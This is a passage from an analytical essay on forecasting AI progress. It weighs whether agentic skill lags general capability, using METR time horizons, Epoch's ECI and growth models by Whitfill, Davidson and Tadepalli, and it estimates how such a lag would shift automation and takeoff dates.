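A substantial general factor therefore remains among models of similar age, which supports the average version of the assumption. Zhu points out that adjusting for date also removes real progress. Effective compute grows over time, so the adjustment removes much of what effective compute is supposed to explain. In a similar study that Zhu cites, removing the effect of model scale instead lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

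David Rein's interviewer on AXRP noticed that, in METR's data, GPT-4 and later models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks as one another, much more so than earlier models. The interviewer wondered whether companies had begun to train on similar material or to target the same software skills. Rein didn't know, and said the pattern might also come from METR having tested the oldest models differently.

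For the frontier-only version, it doesn't matter whether the two skills share a cause, provided both keep rising. But a correlation can't show that they are rising at the same rate. If general scores rise steadily by ten points a year and agentic scores by one, they are still perfectly correlated. A data set dominated by older models could also hide a slowdown in agentic skill for years.

### Deriving time-horizon growth from compute growth

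Rein suggested that the exponential growth of compute might simply be the cause of the exponential growth of time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this idea into a model. They assumed that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute. In the notation used earlier, with C for training compute and S for software efficiency:

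Y = F(C × S)

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of S)

The next step links software progress to compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute X, and new ideas become harder to find as software improves:

dS/dt ∝ S^(1 − β) × X^λ

Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to X^λ / S^β. If experimental compute keeps growing steadily, software growth settles at the rate that keeps this ratio constant, which is λ/β times the growth of X. Assume finally that companies split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that C and X both grow at the same rate g. The result is:

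growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β is fixed, γ must also have been constant. So if compute growth halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, a tenfold increase in compute eventually brings nearly an eightfold increase in the time horizon.

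The model does not treat researchers, human or AI, as a separate input to software progress. It therefore excludes a software-only takeoff, in which AI labour speeds up algorithmic research without more compute. Adding human researchers makes little difference. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers would matter far more, and most of the takeoff models described earlier were built to study their effect.

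The derivation can't test the single-number assumption because the first equation also contains it. The same two trends would have appeared if agency depended on practice environments and spending on them had kept pace with spending on chips. In that case, a slowdown in chips alone would have a different effect from the one the single-number assumption implies.

### The experimental evidence and the seven-year delay

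Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If it is, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after correcting for some models' inefficient ratio of size to data. The results covered about four OOMs of compute, though the line flattened somewhat at the top.

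They considered this evidence limited because it came from only two model families. They also inferred the horizons from other benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, except for some less careful direct measurements of the Llama models. The slope therefore partly measures how exam scores rise with compute, and can't show that the ability to finish long projects rises with those scores.

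The forecast applies the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 if past trends continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches a given horizon later, so more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth. If horizon growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would take one extra year, and a milestone due in 2032 would take four. Delays become much longer if γ also falls as compute rises, and the flattening in the data is weak evidence that it does. In that version of the forecast, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

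The starting trend of seven months per doubling now looks too slow. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take another 5.1 doublings, or three years at seven months per doubling but less than two years at four. On the faster trend, AI would reach that milestone in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. It would reach the same horizon at 80% reliability in late 2028, and halving the growth rate at the start of that year would add only about eight months.

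Faster growth also counts against the theory, because Whitfill and colleagues' derivation starts from a single constant rate. Rein said in September 2025 that since 2024 a four-month doubling time had predicted new models much better than the seven-month trend, although he had little confidence in trends fitted to 10 or 15 points.

Their estimate of γ implies that doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, or two-thirds of an OOM. A doubling every four months would then require two OOMs of effective compute a year, about twice the growth that Forethought estimates. On these figures, the agentic skill of the leading systems has recently grown faster than their effective compute would predict, either because software has improved faster for agentic tasks than for others or because γ is higher for recent leading models than for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This is the opposite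 of an agency lag, but it is also evidence against a fixed relationship between agentic skill and effective compute.

### Comparing the ECI with time horizons

General capability has also grown faster since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem before answering. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year from March 2023. The new trend has been close to a straight line. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year.

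Over the same years, METR's time horizons doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period and the version of the tests. Time horizons grow exponentially and the ECI linearly, but the two scales have different units, so this difference doesn't show that agentic skill is growing faster than general capability. Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a point on that scale has no set equivalent in minutes. The logarithm of the time horizon also grows linearly, so the difference in the shape of the curves depends on the choice of scale.

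A forecaster can still check whether the relationship between the time horizon and the ECI has changed. If agentic skill were falling behind general capability, each doubling of the time horizon would come with a larger rise in the ECI than before.

| Period | ECI points per year | Time-horizon doubling time | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 6 | 7 months | 3.5 |
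| Since reasoning models, slower estimate | 14 | 4 months | 4.7 |
| Since reasoning models, faster estimate | 14 | 3 months | 3.5 |

The number of ECI points per doubling of METR's time horizon is unchanged on the faster estimate and a third higher on the slower one, which would be a mild lag in agentic skill. The periods don't match exactly, because METR's seven-month trend covers 2019 to 2025 and its faster trend begins in early 2024, several months before reasoning models appeared. The comparison gives some support to the frontier-only version and shows no sign of a large lag, at least on tasks like METR's.

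The ECI's inputs include agentic benchmarks, so if agentic scores stalled, the index would rise more slowly and hide part of the gap between agentic skill and general capability. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each level of the ECI. If several leading models in a row scored below the curves for agentic benchmarks, that would suggest agentic skill was lagging. But Epoch AI fits the curves to the same scores, so the low results would gradually pull the curves down.

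The relationship can be loose for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical ECI scores (150.0 and 149.97), but METR's original tests gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly five hours and GPT-5 one of somewhat over two. This fits the earlier finding that Claude models are better agents than expected from their general scores, and it counts against the average version. The result is not secure, because Zhao's processing of the same data gave Opus 4.5 only 132 minutes.

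METR's time-horizon series is also reaching its limit. Rein said that the hardest tasks took people between six and ten hours, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If time horizons doubled every four months from Opus 4.5's level, they would pass 16 hours by mid-2026. After that, the ECI may keep rising while nobody can measure the change in time horizons precisely, so the absence of a visible lag will be weaker evidence that agentic skill has kept pace than it was in 2025.

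### Work that lasts for hours or weeks

The agents that Zheng and colleagues followed kept making progress over many hours, but fewer of them improved as the runs went on. Between the first and last parts of the recorded runs, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100, while the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%.

Across the 29 outside benchmarks, general test scores correlated more strongly with a model's final scores (0.45 on average) than with how often it made late improvements (0.19). Persistence may be a partly separate skill, or capable models may finish improving sooner. On tasks that involved speeding up software systems, three of the four models had made at least 91% of their recorded gains by 60% of the way through, while GLM 5.2 had made 71.5%. There were too few models in each category for the difference between the two correlations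 to show which explanation is right.

Agents can work for much longer when the goal is clear. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR to find the limits of AI coding. Agents work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026, the best model had scored 56%.

This fits poorly with a strong version of the lag hypothesis, in which agents stop working effectively after a few hours however well they answer questions. It supports the frontier-only version for one kind of work. But an existing program already determines most of what to build, which a developer starting a new product has to decide first.

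Good benchmark results have also failed to carry over to ordinary work before. In a randomised METR trial that Rein described, open-source developers weren't faster with AI, and they misjudged how much it helped them. The AI Futures Project's inputs show higher estimates of uplift since then, so the result applies to the tools of that time. It is still a useful warning about the average version, because the models in use then could already do well on short programming tests.

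OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human help. Such tasks would count as failures under METR's method. The figure shows a shortfall in autonomy at one date, but researchers would need the same measurement for several generations of models to show that autonomy is falling further behind general capability.

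## How an agency lag would move automation dates

The delay an agency lag adds to full automation depends on what causes the lag and on whether AI is already speeding up research while agency catches up. An example with invented inputs shows the size of each effect. Suppose full automation is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute away, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, roughly Forethought's estimate of recent growth. With no lag, and with people doing all the research, full automation takes 4 years.

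### Delays when people do all the research

If agency always stays 2 OOMs behind other skills, AI can do everything except work alone for long periods once effective compute has grown by 4 OOMs. It needs another 2 OOMs to work alone for long periods, so full automation takes 6 years. If agency instead rises half as fast per OOM as the forecaster expected, developers need 8 OOMs to reach the level of agency expected at 4, and full automation takes 8 years.

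A single measurement can't distinguish these two cases. At the end of year 4, agency is 2 OOMs behind in both. Full automation is then two years away if the shortfall stays constant, but four years away if agency is rising at half speed. The forecaster needs measurements from at least two dates to see whether the shortfall is growing.

Agency might also depend on another input, such as realistic practice environments. Full automation would then require both enough effective compute and suitable environments. There is no delay if developers have the environments by year 3, but if they don't have them until year 7, full automation takes 7 years, even if effective compute grows faster.

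| Invented case | Years to full automation at 1 OOM a year | At 2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 4 | 2 |
| Agency always 2 OOMs behind | 6 | 3 |
| Agency rises half as fast per OOM | 8 | 4 |
| Practice environments arrive in year 7 | 7 | 7 |

### Delays when AI speeds up research

Now suppose AI takes over part of the research once effective compute has grown by 2 OOMs, and this doubles the speed of progress to 2 OOMs a year. The first 2 OOMs take two years and the remaining 2 take one, so full automation takes three years.

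If the research that AI takes over requires agency, a 2-OOM shortfall delays both the speed-up and the finish. The speed-up comes after 4 OOMs, in year 4, and the last 2 OOMs take one more year, for a total of 5 years. But tools with little agency might still bring the speed-up on time. In that case, developers cross the first 2 OOMs in two years and the remaining 4 in another two, for a total of 4 years. The shortfall then delays the finish by one year instead of two, because AI is already speeding up research when developers cross the extra OOMs.

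The length of takeoff also changes. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks, the point at which Davidson starts counting, when the speed-up begins.

| Invented case | Takeoff begins | Full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| 2-OOM shortfall, speed-up also late | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| 2-OOM shortfall, speed-up on time | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
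| Agency rises half as fast, speed-up also late | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Agency rises half as fast, speed-up on time | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |

If a fixed shortfall in agency delays every stage of takeoff equally, takeoff starts later but lasts just as long. If AI's other skills start takeoff on time, the same shortfall makes it last longer. The 1.7-fold speed-up estimated at Anthropic suggests that AI can provide at least some help with research before it has full agency.

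In reality, AI's contribution would grow gradually instead of doubling the speed of progress in one step. A footnote in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives a smoother toy model. If x is the fraction of the gap still to cross, progress is 1/x times as fast as it would be without AI. If crossing the whole gap without AI takes one unit of time, the last fraction f takes f²/2 units with AI instead of f. Going from 20% to 100% automation means crossing the last 0.8 of the gap, which takes 0.32 units instead of 0.8. This makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast, the same ratio Davidson found in his full simulations.

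With the invented inputs, one unit is four years, so the toy model gives full automation in 2 years, with takeoff lasting 1.3 years. If a 2-OOM shortfall also delays AI's help with research, two years pass at the unassisted speed before the same sequence begins. Full automation then takes 4 years, and takeoff still lasts 1.3 years. If agency instead rises half as fast, every stage takes twice as long, so full automation also takes 4 years but takeoff lasts 2.6 years.

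In Davidson's simulations, how long the extra OOMs take depends heavily on when developers need them. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.4 years for software efficiency and 2.7 years for FLOP per dollar. One year before, the medians are 0.2 and 0.3 years. Excluding growth in spending, effective compute grows by about 0.24 OOMs a year five years before full automation and 2.5 OOMs a year one year before. An extra OOM would therefore take about four years if developers needed it before AI did much of the research, but only about five months near the end. The five-month figure assumes that AI can do nearly all the research by then, which a severe agency lag would prevent.

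The full model shows a similar effect. With an AGI requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, it gives full automation in 2044. Raising the requirement by 3 OOMs, to 10³⁹ FLOP, and the gap to 6 OOMs delays full automation by six years, to 2050. The corresponding change in Bio Anchors, which has no AI feedback, delays its date by twelve years, from 2050 to 2062. Part of the difference comes from the faster growth in spending in Davidson's model. But the requirement for 20% automation rises by only 1 OOM, so developers cover the other 2 of the 3 extra OOMs after AI has begun to help.

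### A late but sudden gain in agency

The missing-input case can make takeoff both later and faster. Suppose that nearly every job needs agency, so AI can do only 10% of tasks until suitable practice environments arrive in year 7. Before then, AI does too little research to speed up progress. Its other skills pass the level needed for full automation in year 4 and are 3 OOMs beyond it by year 7. Developers then spend six months training agents in the new environments, and AI goes from 10% of tasks to all of them in that time. Takeoff from 20% to 100% lasts less than six months, compared with one year in the example without a lag, but it ends in year 7.5 instead of year 3.

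The 2023 forum post *The Agency Overhang* warns that AI systems could become superhuman at tasks people do quickly while remaining poor at planning and carrying out long projects. A new training method, or better scaffolding around an existing model, might then supply the missing skill within weeks or months, or even suddenly during a training run. The post notes that developers were already writing scaffolding that worked with any language model, so improving it wouldn't require a new large training run.

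The strong planner and the agent could be separate systems. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that a goal-directed agent could consult language models that are good at forecasting and planning but don't pursue goals themselves. Even a mediocre agent would then have excellent plans from the start.

The wait also gives companies time to build more computers. If the computing power available to run AI triples every year (another invented figure), a three-year delay lets developers run 27 times as many copies of the agents once they work. Forethought models one possible result, in which a company replaces each AI researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Software progress would then become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because a shortage of compute for experiments limits what the extra labour can do. Forethought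 gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would then happen in less than one year.

These estimates start from full automation, so they fit a sudden arrival better than a gradual one. When AI takes over research in stages, part of the speed-up comes before full automation, and companies and governments see it happening. Even when Forethought modelled a gradual approach to full automation, it found that progress could easily become more than three times as fast.

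Davidson's way of measuring takeoff can hide this kind of jump. If AI without much agency can do 20% of tasks in year 2, takeoff begins then and lasts five and a half years, which looks slow even if most of the automation comes in the last six months. A forecaster who cares how much warning people will get should therefore look at the speed of the final stage as well as the total length.

The possible size of the jump depends on why agency is behind. If developers have merely neglected it, they can catch up quickly once they see that it is profitable. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post, estimates that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, with a reasonable range of zero to 0.9 days, because developers would have already made the easy improvements. If the same ratio applies to delays,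 a two-year lag caused by neglect would delay the final date by about one year, with a range of 0.2 to 2 years.

That estimate assumed that billions of dollars would go into larger models and only millions into agents. AI companies now spend heavily on practice environments and coding agents, so they have probably used up many of the easy improvements. Agency has also improved gradually over several generations of models. Davidson estimates about a 6% chance that AI near human level will jump ahead by more than ten years of ordinary progress. A sudden gain in agency is more plausible for skills that developers still can't train, such as learning on the job, than for software tasks, where agents have already improved steadily.

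### What higher reliability costs in time

Requiring higher reliability can delay automation even if every trend continues. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take at most about 3.4 more doublings (log₂(167/16)) at 50% reliability and about 5.75 (log₂(167/3.1)) at 80%.

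| Doubling time | One working month at 50% reliability | At 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 months, or July 2027 | 23 months, or April 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months, or May 2028 | 40 months, or September 2029 |

The higher threshold therefore delays the milestone by about nine months if the doubling time is four months, and by about 16 months if it is seven. Kwa and colleagues found the seven-month doubling time from 2019 onward. The four-month figure is closer to recent growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* update (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and Malo and colleagues found about 129.

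Growth may not stay at either rate. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If the doubling time stays at four months until January 2027 and is seven months after that, the 50% milestone takes about 18 months, four more than without the slowdown, and the 80% milestone takes about 34 months, eleven more than without it.

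Measurement error could move these dates by as much as the choice of threshold does. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours at 50% reliability, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 14 months at four months per doubling. The model's horizon at 80% reliability is 70 minutes, with an interval from 27 to 170 minutes.

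The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also varies by model. It was six for Claude Opus 4.5, ten for Opus 4.6, and about five for the early version of Mythos Preview, or more if that model's true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by 1.3 doublings and the 80% horizon by only 0.5. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by at least 1.7 doublings and the 80% horizon by 1.9. The intervals around these estimates are wide, so the higher ratio for Opus 4.6 may have been noise rather than the start of a reliability lag.

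Changes in METR's tasks also affect the trend. Its new task set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Together, such changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the AI models were the same. With a doubling time of 165 days, reaching the 80% milestone would take 31 months, six months longer than with 131 days.

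The 16-hour figure is also at the limit of what METR can measure. According to Tadepalli, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks that METR put at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest. The longest completed task took 18.5 hours, about a ninth of a working month. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon was already 32 hours, the dates in the first column would be one doubling earlier, or four to seven months, and those in the second wouldn't change. The calculation also assumes that difficulty for AI increases with task length in the same way at 100 hours as at ten.

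### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

The discussion so far has assumed how much AI speeds up research. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper examines whether the acceleration could sustain itself without additional compute or human researchers.

Earlier growth models often add all research labour together, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Enough copies of a weak AI model could also do the work of a strong one in these growth models.

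Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute (the computation used to run AI) on those tasks. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" to mean inference compute multiplied by this efficiency, expressed as a number of human researchers. The term refers here to an amount of automated research labour, X, rather than the size of a training run.

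As in Davidson's model, the human work that remains limits output. Even with unlimited AI labour, L human researchers can produce at most:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, like Davidson's ρ, sets how severe the bottlenecks are. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the exponent is about 2.6, so if AI can do 80% of the tasks, research output can rise at most about 62-fold.

The amount of AI labour sets another limit, because total output can't exceed L + X. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute to do the work of 3,000 more. Its output can't exceed that of 4,000 researchers, and it reaches that level when AI can do 75% of the tasks. If AI then learns the other 25%, output doesn't rise, because the company only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

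Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, so each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the maximum output that the remaining human work allows. With g for a yearly growth rate, the conditions are:

efficiency returns = g(efficiency) / g(research input) > 1

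capability returns = k × s × g(time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × g(research input)) > 1

Compute is fixed in this scenario, so s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software. The parameter k describes how quickly the remaining human work shrinks as the horizon grows.

Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies to estimate that research input grows at a rate of 0.86 a year, and puts efficiency growth at 0.92. These are continuous rates, so 0.86 means that staff numbers multiply by about 2.4 each year. The efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is just enough for acceleration. The capability returns are 3.45, calculated from a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, a software share of 0.46 and a k of 1.31.

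Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by much more than the margin for efficiency. Tadepalli's figure combines four estimates. Half the weight goes to one based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA, a science benchmark, which alone gives returns of 1.36. Another counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, and would give returns of about 0.1.

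Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency is more likely to be the limit. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

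Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions, not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the tightest limit, and includes better-than-human research taste only as a gain in efficiency. Forethought's median for the returns to software research is 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), which is close to Tadepalli's efficiency figure. But Forethought's model starts from full automation, so it has no capability condition.

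### Whether task length decides what AI can automate

In estimating capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to its time horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli estimated how much work is left at each horizon from 96 of METR's tasks that people had completed, weighted by the hours they took. Tasks longer than four hours accounted for 74% of those hours. Above that length, a k of 1.31 means each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

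Under this assumption, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours implies that AI could already do about 88% of the work, and that unlimited AI labour could multiply research output more than 200-fold. Its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours implies that AI could do less than 26%, and that even unlimited AI labour could only roughly double output. How close the system looks to replacing researchers therefore depends on how often it has to succeed.

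Tadepalli points out that the threshold doesn't affect the capability returns, because the formula uses only the growth of the horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found the same doubling time at both success rates. This is a good reply on whether acceleration could sustain itself, but it doesn't settle when AI will be able to do most of the research, because that depends on the level of the horizon.

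Task length is also an imperfect guide to what an agent can do, since Claude Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks and reliably completed some much longer ones. This adds little error to Tadepalli's estimate if AI masters the difficult tasks of every length at the same pace as the easy ones. But if 20% of research hours, spread over tasks of all lengths, required a kind of judgement that AI didn't gain as its horizon grew, AI could never do more than 80% of the work. Research output could still rise up to 62-fold, but the capability condition would eventually fail however long the horizon became.

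The evidence for k is thin. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took longer than four hours, but AI research includes projects that last months. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, which would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. A study of open-source programming gives a k of 1.87, but its organisers asked for tasks of at most two hours.

This model counts part of agentic capability as efficiency, because it treats doing the same task better as getting more output from each unit of compute. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, even if software can identify the failures at no cost. Unreliable agents therefore supply less research labour from the same computers. If reliability improves more slowly than the cost of running AI falls, benchmarks that measure only that cost will overstate the growth of useful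 labour. The efficiency returns leave almost no margin for such an error.

How an agency lag affects the capability returns depends on the form the lag takes. A fixed shortfall shortens the horizon but does not slow its growth, so the returns stay at 3.45. Acceleration starts later but can still sustain itself. If the horizon grows half as fast, the returns fall to about 1.7, and efficiency is still the tighter limit. Agency would become the tighter limit if the horizon took more than about 14 months to double. The margin is smaller in the simulations, where the capability returns have a median of 2.01, which halves to almost exactly 1.

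If agency can't improve until another input arrives, the horizon may hardly grow in the meantime. Capability returns would then be close to zero, and cheaper AI labour couldn't make up for the tasks that only people can do. The 3.45 estimate doesn't rule this out, because it comes from years when the horizon was growing quickly.

The software share is another weak point. Tadepalli takes 0.46 from Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which a gain from software counts as much as an equal gain from more FLOP. Tadepalli's range of 0.31 to 0.71 reflects uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress but keeps that assumption. If most of the recent growth in agency came from larger training runs, the share could be lower. A hypothetical share of 0.2 would give capability returns of 1.5, and a share below about 0.13 would give returns below 1. Better software could then keep raising general test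 scores on a fixed stock of computers while the time horizon grew too slowly for the acceleration to sustain itself.
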